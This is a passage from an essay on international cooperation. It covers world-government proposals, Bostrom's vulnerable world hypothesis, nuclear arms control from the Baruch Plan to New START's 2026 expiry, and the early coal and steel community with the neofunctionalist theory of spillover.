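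The United World Federalists, an American campaign group, wanted a world government "universal and strong enough to prevent armed conflict between nations" (quoted in Joseph Preston Baratta, *The Clark-Sohn Plan*). It would have direct authority over individuals in the matters assigned to it. *World Peace through Law* (Ranney, 2009) summarises the reasoning that when mediation fails, states can resolve a conflict only by war or by law, and that law is worth having only if courts and police can enforce it on individuals. A court can try a minister who orders an illegal weapon, whereas punishing a state means sanctions or war against its whole population. However, states can also leave a conflict unresolved, and deterrence can hold it in check for decades.

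The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn turned these ideas into detailed amendments to the UN Charter in *World Peace through World Law* (1958). In Baratta's account of the plan, the world's peoples would elect the General Assembly, which would take over the main responsibility for peace. An Executive Council without a veto would replace the Security Council. Every state would give up all its armed forces in stages over ten years, leaving a World Peace Force as the only armed body. World courts could try individuals, including heads of government.

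For political disputes that do not suit a court, Clark and Sohn proposed a World Conciliation Board of five mediators and a World Equity Tribunal of fifteen people whom the Assembly would elect for life. The tribunal could recommend a settlement, which would become binding if four-fifths of the Assembly accepted it. A state that then refused to comply would face economic sanctions and, as a last resort, military ones.

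Baratta calls the plan minimalist because it dealt with war and left most other problems to states, although easier amendment would have let the world body's powers grow. But a body that holds all the weapons is minimal only in its legal powers. Robert Hutchins of the University of Chicago and other academics had aimed at justice as well as peace in their maximalist draft constitution of 1948.

Parts of the plan soon appeared in official diplomacy. In September 1961 American and Soviet negotiators produced the McCloy-Zorin agreement, a set of principles for complete disarmament in stages. It provided for verification at every stage, an inspection body that no state could veto, and a UN peace force. Although the agreement was detailed, it did not produce disarmament. Baratta thinks that the insecurities and nationalist traditions of a world without order overwhelmed it, and that the Cuban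 missile crisis, the Kennedy assassination and the Vietnam War made people forget it.

### A world state that nobody need intend

The political scientist Alexander Wendt expects a world state to arrive whether or not anyone campaigns for it. In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003), he guesses that this will take 100 to 200 years, though his argument does not depend on the date. He defines a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. A world state therefore requires countries to stop seeing each other as physical threats, treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and accept binding common decisions about the use of force. National armies could survive under common command, and countries could keep their own cultures, economies and local politics. A completed European Union extended to the whole globe would meet this definition.

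Two forces drive the process. People and groups want recognition, which means that others accept them as having rights and may not kill them at will. Meanwhile anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, lets them fight for recognition and pushes them to build weapons that make fighting ever more costly. Wendt describes five stages:

1. States recognise no one's rights, and conquest is normal. Equal rivals wear each other out and eventually accept each other's sovereignty.
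2. States no longer try to destroy each other but still fight limited wars. The people who would die in them press their leaders to stop.
3. States settle disputes peacefully but have no duty to help a victim if one of them turns aggressive.
4. States promise to defend each other, but any of them can still withdraw and rearm.
5. A world state takes away the right to make war alone.

Great powers have the least to gain from the last step toward a world government. Wendt responds that small states and armed groups will threaten them more as destructive weapons spread, and that middle-sized states may federate against them. Refusing to join would then become more dangerous than joining.

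As evidence of a long trend, Wendt cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. He acknowledges that much of that consolidation came through conquest. Decolonisation also reversed it for a time in the twentieth century. He allows that an outside shock, such as a plague or an asteroid, could stop the process. A large nuclear war is harder to treat as an outside shock, because the growth of destructive weapons is part of his mechanism, and such a war might end the states system before anyone had learned from it how to replace that system.

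Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects to Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable. Constructivists, including Wendt, hold that people make the ideas that govern relations between states and can remake them. On that view, a world state is possible, but people may choose otherwise.

Wendt's theory includes something like transfer. States that have enjoyed a peaceful border have a reason to defend the neighbour across it, and doing so deepens their sense of belonging together. But fear of worse weapons also gives states a reason to unite, so even if history followed his five stages, it would be hard to tell how much the states had learned from the earlier ones.

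### Two powers for a vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade.

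Three things define the present condition. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. States also have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

Bostrom thinks two capacities together could stabilise most vulnerable worlds. The first is preventive policing so reliable that no small group could carry out an act of mass destruction. He illustrates this with a tag that everyone wears around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software checks the recordings for suspicious behaviour. The second is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have strong incentives to defect.

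The capacity states need depends on the danger. They would need policing if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. They would need global governance if a weapon gave a decisive advantage to whichever state struck first, and Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligence could create similar pressures. They would need both if one person could make a pathogen capable of killing billions, because a single state that refused to police its citizens would endanger everyone.

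Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether these powers would be worth having on balance. His argument does not favour a democratic federation in particular, since under the hypothesis one superpower able to impose its will on other states in an emergency would be enough.

Bostrom had earlier coined a wider term, "singleton", for a world under unified control. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine or a moral code that enforced itself everywhere. All of these would be able to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races and a wasteful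 scramble to colonise space.

Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually. One group might gain a decisive technological lead, or support might build gradually as coordination problems become more pressing. A catastrophe could speed this up, as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Practice on smaller problems could plausibly help the gradual route, but it would matter much less if one group took control.

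### One founding act or many steps

Many federalists distrusted gradual progress. In an open letter promoting Reves's book, Einstein, Senator J. William Fulbright and others wrote that the new UN Charter offered only peace by luck, and that the world's peoples could have peace by law if they wanted it. On this view, half-measures such as treaties use up the brief period when people are afraid enough to give up sovereignty. Because treaties also leave each state as the final judge of its own obligations, a government could become very good at negotiating them without coming any closer to accepting a court that can overrule it.

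There was such a period of interest after 1945. A 1949 House resolution, reproduced in *A History of Global Governance* (2020), had 111 co-sponsors and called for making it a fundamental aim of American foreign policy to develop the UN into a world federation. Congress never adopted it. Baratta thinks Clark and Sohn's 1958 book came very late to take the opportunity that the Allied victory had opened. But this doesn't show that the UN caused the delay. Rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union might have prevented a federation even if the UN had never existed.

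Gradualists replied that people obey a common law only if they already feel part of a common society. In the 1940s, several realist critics of the federalists agreed that peace would eventually require global political integration, but they wanted a world community to grow first. David Mitrany's functionalism, under which states would share practical tasks one by one, was also gradualist.

Bostrom's argument partly supports both sides. He argues that waiting for an emergency is risky because international agreements can take decades, while the time between recognising a danger and needing protection from it may be short. But he advises anyone who wants to start now to look first at partial solutions, such as tracking dangerous biological materials, screening laboratory staff and strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. He warns that these would cover only some dangers, and perhaps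 only for a time. He does not claim that they would grow into the general capacity he thinks a vulnerable world would need.

Clark and Sohn combined the two approaches. States would adopt the whole constitution at once and then disarm in steps, so each could check on the others before giving up more. This resembles the gradual path that worked best in Beijing, but the last steps would be the hardest. Ten hidden bombs barely matter when both sides have thousands, but they could decide a war once everyone else has none. The temptation to cheat therefore grows as disarmament succeeds. Bostrom's suggestions include having the global institution keep its own nuclear arsenal as a buffer against a state that rearms. That would reduce the danger from cheating by giving the institution an arsenal that nobody else could match.

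### Tyranny and permanence

People can sometimes escape a bad state, and its neighbours may overtake it, invade it or show its citizens a better way to live. Bostrom points out that none of these protections would work in a bad singleton. If surveillance and mind control became good enough to prevent any internal challenge, it might last for ever. Even a government that wasn't cruel could do permanent damage if it were captured by one ideology and forbade the experiments that might show that ideology to be wrong.

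Wendt replies that a world state that denied its people equal recognition would face revolts until it changed or broke up, so a lasting world state is unlikely to be despotic. This assumes that rebels can eventually win, which the surveillance Bostrom describes might prevent. Wendt also makes a fair point about the present world, that sovereignty is already a kind of despotism towards foreigners, since a state can kill them without answering to them.

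Bostrom suggests several safeguards. A good singleton could deliberately preserve different societies within it. A surveillance system could require permission from several independent bodies before anyone used it. A careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one from starting in a crisis. He does not know how likely such safeguards are to work. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and points to the downsides of relying too much on governance.

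The case for a world government depends heavily on how much states can reduce risk through more limited cooperation. Suppose, for illustration, that a world of separate states runs a 0.5% risk of permanent ruin each year, or about 39% over a century. A world state that removed this risk would look better over that century even if it had a 20% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, provided that the two outcomes were equally bad. But if ordinary treaties could halve the yearly risk, the risk over the century would fall to about 22%, and the world state would have almost no advantage.

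### Loyalty and consent

A world government would also need people to accept decisions that go against them. In *World Law and World Reform*, the philosopher Susanne Langer wrote, "Our interests are global, our consciences are tribal." But she thought people readily attach their feelings to political institutions, which serve as steady symbols of their values. If so, loyalty to a world government might develop after its founding rather than before, which would strengthen the case for creating it in a single act.

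In a paper published by the World Government Research Network, a critic of Wendt fears that this loyalty would be shallow, because a world with no enemies would have no real friends either, and nothing people would sacrifice themselves for. Wendt replies that nations would keep their identities and that a world state would have to recognise them. It could also define itself against its own violent past, as Germany does against the Nazi state. The German example is only partly reassuring, because Germans also share a language and can distinguish themselves from their neighbours.

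A simpler objection is that governments will not agree. Edwin Borchard, in a note published alongside *The Problem of World Government*, saw no evidence after the war that states would voluntarily give up sovereignty. Amending the UN Charter requires ratification by two-thirds of the members, now 129 of 193, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so any one of the five can block the abolition of its own veto.

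### Charter reform in 2026

*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) reports that world government had returned to mainstream scholarship by then, and people are still drafting plans. *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century*, from the Global Challenges Foundation, proposes a revised UN Charter that would create an International Security Force and let the International Court of Justice rule on disputes without the consent of the states involved. The Global Governance Forum, which advocates a second UN Charter, names Clark and Einstein among its inspirations in *Protocols Complementary to the Second United Nations Charter*.

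The geographer Joseph Schwartzberg proposed a smaller change, which Oughton explains in *Summary of Schwartzberg's Transforming the UN System*. States' votes in the General Assembly would be weighted, so Tuvalu's share, for example, would fall from 0.52% to 0.173%. Resolutions on global questions would become binding if they won two-thirds of the weighted votes and the support of states representing most of the world's population. For graver matters, such as a request for sanctions, the threshold could rise to 75% of the votes and two-thirds of the population. Schwartzberg thought amending a few sentences of the Charter would be enough, but the permanent members of the Security Council could block even those amendments.

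Campaigners for a UN parliamentary assembly have found a way around that obstacle. The General Assembly could set it up under Article 22 of the Charter, which allows it to create subsidiary bodies without an amendment. Campaigners want the parliamentary assembly to begin as an advisory body of national legislators, which might later gain direct elections and a share in decisions. As of December 2026, the General Assembly had not created it, each state still had one vote in the General Assembly, and the five permanent members of the Security Council still had their vetoes.

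## Nuclear weapons from the Baruch Plan to New START

While the world federalists were campaigning, the United States made a narrower proposal to put everything dangerous about atomic energy, eventually including its own bombs, under an international body. The proposal had failed by early 1947. Over the next six decades, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) negotiated a series of much smaller agreements, a few of which became quite far-reaching. The nuclear record therefore includes both an attempt to start with the hardest problem and a long attempt to work up to it.

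### International ownership

In early 1946 five consultants to the State Department, among them the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, spent seven weeks studying how to control the atomic bomb. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who led the committee above them, and David Lilienthal, their chairman. The consultants started out looking for a good inspection system and concluded that inspection alone could not control the bomb.

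Producing atomic power and producing a bomb involve much of the same work, so an inspector in a national plant would have to judge the owners' intentions. One uranium enrichment plant would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. The consultants doubted that able scientists would want a career of looking for bad faith. They also pointed out that inspectors cannot search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they don't know about.

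They proposed an Atomic Development Authority instead. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and the plants that made bomb material, and do its own research on explosives so that no government could get ahead of it. States could still run safer facilities, such as small research reactors, under licence. Ownership would make cheating much easier to spot, because any mine the Authority didn't run would be a violation. If states could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to find out where each mine's output went. The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that no government could gain a big lead by seizing the ones on its own soil.

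Control would begin with raw materials, move on to production plants and reach explosives last. The United States would disclose its secrets in roughly the same order. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures, which other governments would need just to discuss the plan, might save a capable country one year of a five-year bomb programme. The United States could keep making bombs at first, and the consultants wanted it to remain relatively secure if the plan collapsed halfway.

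The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946 in a speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He added fixed penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and insisted that no great power could veto them. He reckoned that a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had once the controls were working.

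The planners expected early cooperation to make later cooperation easier. The UN resolution that set up the negotiations called for separate stages, each of which would build the confidence needed for the next. The consultants hoped that atomic control would create patterns of cooperation that states could use in other fields. Baruch compared atomic control to learning the letter A, after which a man can learn the rest of the alphabet. States never agreed to the first stage, so these expectations were never tested.

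### Who disarms first

Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a convention under which states would promise not to use or make atomic weapons and would destroy their stocks within three months. Australian diplomats at the meeting reported that he also wanted two committees, one to deal with the exchange of scientific information and the other to deal with preventing military use, including policing and sanctions (*Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs*, 1946).

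The two plans put the same steps in opposite orders, and each order put one side at risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would give up its bomb project and let foreign geologists survey its territory while the United States still had bombs. If the plan then broke down, the Soviet Union would have lost years of work. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone had a working way to check whether the Soviet Union was building some. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, objected that mere bans had a bad record. According to *SOVIET’S PROPOSAL*, a July 1946 newspaper account in Papers Past, he recalled that major states had signed the 1925 protocol against gas and germ warfare and then kept building up stocks.

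Neither side changed its position. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb, reports that the Soviet Union would not give up its veto and abstained when the UN commission voted on the plan at the end of December. The United States was sending its soldiers home while Soviet troops remained in eastern Europe, and it would not give up the bomb without controls.

Historians emphasise different reasons for the Baruch Plan's failure. nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) points out that a majority vote in the new Authority would have favoured the United States and its friends. Scholars reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* also blame excessive secrecy, concern for sovereignty, American domestic politics and the beginning of the Cold War, and some of them think Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance.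 The Soviet documents in UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable, in which case changing the order of the plan's steps would not have produced one.

The Baruch Plan's failure is hard to blame on a lack of practice. The United States and the Soviet Union had just won a war as allies, helped to found the United Nations and put the Nazi leaders on trial together. Baruch offered the Nuremberg trial as a model for punishing individuals who broke the rules. This experience didn't help the two governments agree on who would be left without a bomb.

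### The agency that inspects

President Eisenhower revived part of the idea in December 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, to an agency that would make it available for peaceful uses. The Soviet Union at first refused to discuss this unless states renounced the use of nuclear weapons. It later dropped the condition and helped draft the agency's statute.

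The IAEA, which opened in 1957, both promotes and polices atomic energy and has an international staff, as the 1946 plans had proposed, but it was not given control of mines and plants. Its statute sends violations to the Security Council, where the veto still applies. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually have this agency in mind. States could accept it because it required much less of them than the Baruch Plan would have.

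Inspection, which the agency calls safeguards, grew in small steps. The first rules, from 1961, covered only reactors that produced less than 100 megawatts of heat. The agency extended them to larger reactors in 1964, plants that extract plutonium from used fuel in 1966, and fuel factories in 1968. In 1964 the United States opened its Yankee power reactor in Massachusetts to the agency, which gave inspectors a large plant to learn on. The United States also began handing over to the agency the inspections it had been doing under supply agreements with other countries.

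This work contributed directly to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which all members except the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. American and Soviet negotiators left the article on inspection blank in their drafts of August 1967 because they could not agree on it. The following January, they assigned inspection to the IAEA. They thus wrote an existing inspectorate, with seven years of rules behind it, into a much larger treaty, which makes this one of the clearest historical cases of transfer.

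The basic method resembles a bank audit. For each plant, inspectors work out

missing material = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock).

Inspectors check the operator's books, weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras so they don't have to measure everything again. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. In a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% is 80 kilograms, ten times that amount. So the consultants of 1946 had a point about large plants, where accountancy is not enough without extensive use of cameras and people on site.

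The NPT brought in many more countries, but this required concessions on inspections. West Germany, Japan and other industrial states worried about commercial secrets. In the talks on detailed rules in 1970 and 1971, they won limits on routine inspections, so that inspectors would normally visit only agreed points in the plants a state had declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency kept the right to ask for special inspections elsewhere but hardly used it.

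Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and accounted for the reactor fuel there. But they missed a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. They found it after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the Security Council gave the International Atomic Energy Agency the right to go anywhere in the country.

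Iraq had relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used during the Second World War and later declassified, so this was not the unfamiliar process the consultants had feared. The trouble was that the inspectors had no routine for looking outside the declared buildings. Two decades of practice had made them good at confirming what a state told them, but that skill was of little use for finding what a state left out.

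The agency then changed quickly. In 1992 its board reaffirmed the right to special inspections at undeclared sites, and its staff began to use satellite images and other intelligence from member states and to analyse traces of nuclear material on cloth swipes. That same year, laboratory analysis of samples from North Korea indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted.

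Several states volunteered to let the agency test new methods on them, and in 1997 the board approved a Model Additional Protocol that gave the agency legal authority to use many of these methods. A state that accepts it must describe its uranium mines, its relevant research and its manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts. It must also admit inspectors at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. More than 140 states have brought such a protocol into force.

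The shock of Iraq and the end of the Cold War created the political will for this. But the agency could act within a year or so because it already had inspectors, laboratories and a board that met regularly. Without the IAEA, governments would have had to create these first.

Enforcement improved much less than detection. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported this to the Security Council, which imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year North Korea first tested a bomb. The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and the agency has never been responsible for counting the nuclear powers' weapons, which was the problem the Baruch Plan tried to solve.

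### From a teletype line to inspectors at the factory gate

The superpowers' agreements with each other began with one on communication. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a teletype link, the hotline. Diplomats had discussed such a link before the crisis. Semyon Tsarapkin, who signed the agreement for the Soviet Union, had also led its delegation to the nuclear test ban talks that began in 1958.

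Those talks produced the partial test ban that August. In 1958 scientists from both blocs had met in Geneva to work out how to detect explosions, and their governments then argued for years over how many inspections the Soviet Union would accept. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain put forward a draft that left out underground tests and therefore needed no inspectors. The Soviet Union rejected it. In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow used that draft as the basis for the treaty, which they finished in ten days. Gromyko, by then foreign minister, signed it. The treaty was not very deep, since both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground.

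The NPT came out of a Geneva committee that the two superpowers chaired jointly. The UN General Assembly had endorsed the committee in December 1961 and asked it to negotiate complete disarmament on the basis of the McCloy-Zorin principles. John McCloy, who negotiated those principles for the United States, had sat on Acheson's committee in 1946.

On the day the NPT opened for signature, President Johnson announced that the superpowers would hold talks on limiting their own missiles. These became the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, had worked on setting up the IAEA in the 1950s and had pressed for a direct line to Moscow before one existed. SALT produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and a five-year freeze on missile launchers. Each side would use its own satellites to check the other's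 compliance, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or conceal what they were used to monitor. A joint commission would deal with complaints.

Later negotiators reused much of this. In the first round of SALT, the Soviet delegation worked from American figures for Soviet missiles, but in the second it provided its own. SALT II, which the United States never ratified, counted every missile of a given type as having multiple warheads if a side had tested that type with them. The START treaty of 1991 assigned a number of warheads to each missile type in much the same way.

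The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of missiles and brought the major change in verification. Paul Nitze, who had been on the SALT delegation, led the American side when the talks began in 1981. Each side sent inspectors to the other's bases, and American inspectors kept a permanent watch at the gate of the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. The agency that the United States created in 1988 to run INF inspections later ran START inspections too, and the watch at Votkinsk continued under START.

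| Agreement | What it restricted | How the parties checked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Their own detectors | Still in force |
| NPT, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more states | IAEA inspectors | Still in force, though North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| SALT I freeze, 1972 | Numbers of missile launchers | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
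| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences, at first to two sites each | Satellites | The US left in 2002 |
| INF, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, data exchange, inspectors | The US left in 2019 |
| START, 1991 | 6,000 counted warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Satellites, data exchange, inspectors | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers each | Satellites, data exchange, up to 18 inspections a year | Expired in 2026 |

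The negotiations for START took nine years, with a long break, while those for its successor, New START, took about one. The second team had a treaty to copy and people who had spent fifteen years carrying it out. U.S.-Russian relations were also fairly good in 2009, so practice was not the only reason for the speed.

### Fear, parity and satellites

Fear after the Cuban crisis explains well why the hotline and the test ban came in 1963. Khrushchev accepted that summer what he had turned down two months before the crisis, and the earlier work explains why a proposal was ready. But fear does not explain the later treaties very well, because the agreements grew deeper as the memory of Cuba faded.

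Rough parity looks more important to SALT than the smaller agreements that came before it. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected an American appeal to limit missile defences. A year later, as the Soviet Union was catching up in long-range missiles, it agreed to talks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports a similar argument that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could devastate the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. On this view, the Baruch Plan failed in 1946 because only the United States had the bomb, and Soviet weapons production over the next twenty years did much more than the smaller agreements to make later treaties possible.

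Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The arrival of a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations and lower military spending, explains the treaty much better than nuclear parity does.

Satellites help explain what the superpowers chose to limit. The United States first recovered photographs of Soviet territory from orbit in 1960. Analysts could count missile silos in satellite photographs but could not see how many warheads each missile carried, so SALT I froze launchers and did not limit warheads. Both sides then fitted more warheads to each missile. But satellites had been working for more than a decade before the superpowers agreed to limit missiles, so the ability to check compliance was not enough by itself to produce an agreement.

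Together, these rival explanations account fairly well for when the superpowers wanted an agreement. Practice explains more about how fast they could then write one and how closely they could check compliance. Nobody in 1963 could have written the START inspection rules, even if relations had been excellent.

The number of warheads is a poor measure of either. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world total peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, after more than two decades of arms control, and had fallen by 83%, to about 12,187, at the start of 2026. Officials often credit arms control agreements with the fall, but Kristensen and colleagues note that the overwhelming majority of it came in the 1990s. START was operating for much of that decade, but it required the parties to remove missiles, bombers and launchers, not to destroy warheads,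 and the Cold War had also just ended. In the autumn of 1991, Gorbachev and President Bush also announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, without a treaty or inspectors.

### How the treaties came apart

The first treaty to end was the ABM Treaty, which the United States left in 2002 to build defences against states such as North Korea. Russia responded by abandoning START II, a treaty requiring further cuts that had never come into force. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, which Russia denied. The United States also disliked being bound by limits that did not apply to China, and it withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019.

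New START lasted longer and is the better test of whether practised habits survive bad relations. Inspections continued for six years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, stopped only with the pandemic in March 2020, and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, though both sides said they would keep to the limits until the treaty expired. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads on 540 missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. The procedures therefore survived one serious quarrel but not a major war in Europe, and the limits lasted about three years longer than the procedures.

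New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep respecting its central limits for a year if the United States did the same. President Trump declined, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that would include China, as Daryl Kimball recounts in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months ran out in August, the two sides had no dialogue at all, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant for *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

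China complicates any successor to New START. It has about 620 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for Russia and the United States, and has long argued that those two should make deep cuts before it joins in. It also has very little experience of such talks. Chinese and American officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China then declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The United States had already broken off strategic talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. It now has no arms limits or negotiations with either country, although it has half a century of practice with Russia and almost none with China. That practice has left a set of texts and some experienced people, who are becoming scarcer. No one who became an inspector after March 2020 has carried out a New START inspection.

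On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries' leaders in this format. They repeated a phrase from 1985, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The statement contained no steps towards limits, though Xi did not repeat the demand for American and Russian cuts first, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). There was no timetable, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply, Reuters reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The three countries, with France and Britain, have practised regular dialogue on nuclear matters since about 2010, but Kimball points out that it has produced no tangible results on arms control.

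Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reports that the day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for saying that formal talks would begin, whether with the United States alone or with China as well. The number of usable warheads is growing again. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) expects the world total to start rising too, because the nuclear powers are dismantling old warheads more slowly and deploying new ones faster. In May 2026 the NPT review conference ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row.

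## European integration after the coal and steel community

The nuclear treaties left each government in charge of its own weapons. In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg went further in a less dangerous field, agreeing to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority whose decisions bound them. Half a century later the six and some of their neighbours shared a market, a court whose rulings override national law, and a currency. No other group of states has integrated so far from such a narrow start, and scholars based the main theory of transfer between fields on this case.

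### From technical agencies to spillover

David Mitrany, the gradualist critic of the world federalists, wanted states to set up a separate international agency for each practical task, such as running railways or controlling disease. *International functionalism and democracy* explains his functionalism as the view that institutions work best if their form and powers follow from their function. A shipping agency might cover the world and a river commission only three countries, without anyone first having to settle who was sovereign. He expected that as the agencies produced results, people would learn to use the same method for other needs. Mitrany (1948) was impatient with grand designs, writing "I do not represent a theory. I represent an anxiety" in *The Functional Approach to World Organization*.

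Functionalism is close to the simplest form of the practice claim, but it assumes that some needs are not political. Hooghe and Marks (2005) note in *The Neofunctionalists Were (almost) Right* that functionalists treated political conflict as irrelevant or harmful. Coal and steel could never be purely technical matters, because closing a mine puts particular people out of work and Germany had used its steel to arm two invasions of France within thirty years.

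The political scientist Ernst Haas put the conflict back in. Haas (1958), in *The Uniting of Europe*, studied how the coal and steel community changed what politicians, firms and unions expected from it. His approach, neofunctionalism, takes everyone involved to be pursuing their own interests. Its central idea is spillover, the process by which integration in one field creates pressure for integration in others. Haas set it out again in his part of *International Integration*, an encyclopedia entry by Haas, Hanreider and colleagues. With coal as the example, it works roughly like this:

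1. Governments merge one sector and find that it does not work well alone. The six abolished tariffs on coal, but their railways charged more for coal that crossed a border, so the common authority had to take up freight rates too.
2. Firms, unions and parties start to want more from the common body. They form associations across borders, and their ties with allies at home weaken. Socialists may hope for a larger welfare state and liberals for freer trade, but both can support the same next step.
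3. Officials of the common body broker compromises between governments, and these usually give some agency a wider task.
4. Neighbours find it costly to stay outside. Britain, Denmark, Norway and Ireland had all applied to join by 1962.

Haas thought a first task would spread in this way only if it was specific, economically important, and impossible to complete without new powers. Uniform road signs, for example, are too trivial. He also thought joint defence spread less readily than common markets.

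In Haas's account of spillover, governments take on the next task because the first is going badly and people blame the common body's lack of power. Unlike practice, this process does not depend on anyone getting better at cooperating. A small agreement that works well on its own creates no such pressure, however much its members learn from it.

Haas also allowed that governments could learn the opposite lesson, decide they had given up more control than they intended with their first step, and retreat. He saw little reason to think this less likely than further integration. The theory is therefore hard to refute, since both outcomes fit it.

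### Coal, armies and the common market

Jean Monnet, the French planner behind the coal and steel treaty, wanted above all to end the danger of war between France and Germany. Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Transformations in World Politics*, call the treaty his second-best strategy. Any future war would need coal and steel. Both industries were also in decline, which gave governments a reason to share the cost of shrinking them. The High Authority, which ran the community, started work in August 1952 with Monnet as its president.

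A much bolder plan, for a European army, was already under way. After the Korean War broke out in 1950, the United States wanted to rearm West Germany, and France proposed putting German soldiers into a European army instead of a German one. The six governments signed the treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952. The French National Assembly rejected it in August 1954 by 319 votes to 264, and West Germany joined NATO with its own army the next year.

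Critics of Haas often cite this defeat. The Japanese scholar Kamo Takehiko, quoted in *E.B・ハースの統合論*, concluded that the "software" politics of welfare cannot easily replace the "hardware" politics of defence. He may be right, but the defeat is a poor test of spillover because the governments signed the defence treaty before the High Authority opened. Experience with coal and steel therefore did not produce the plan and had only two years to help it pass.

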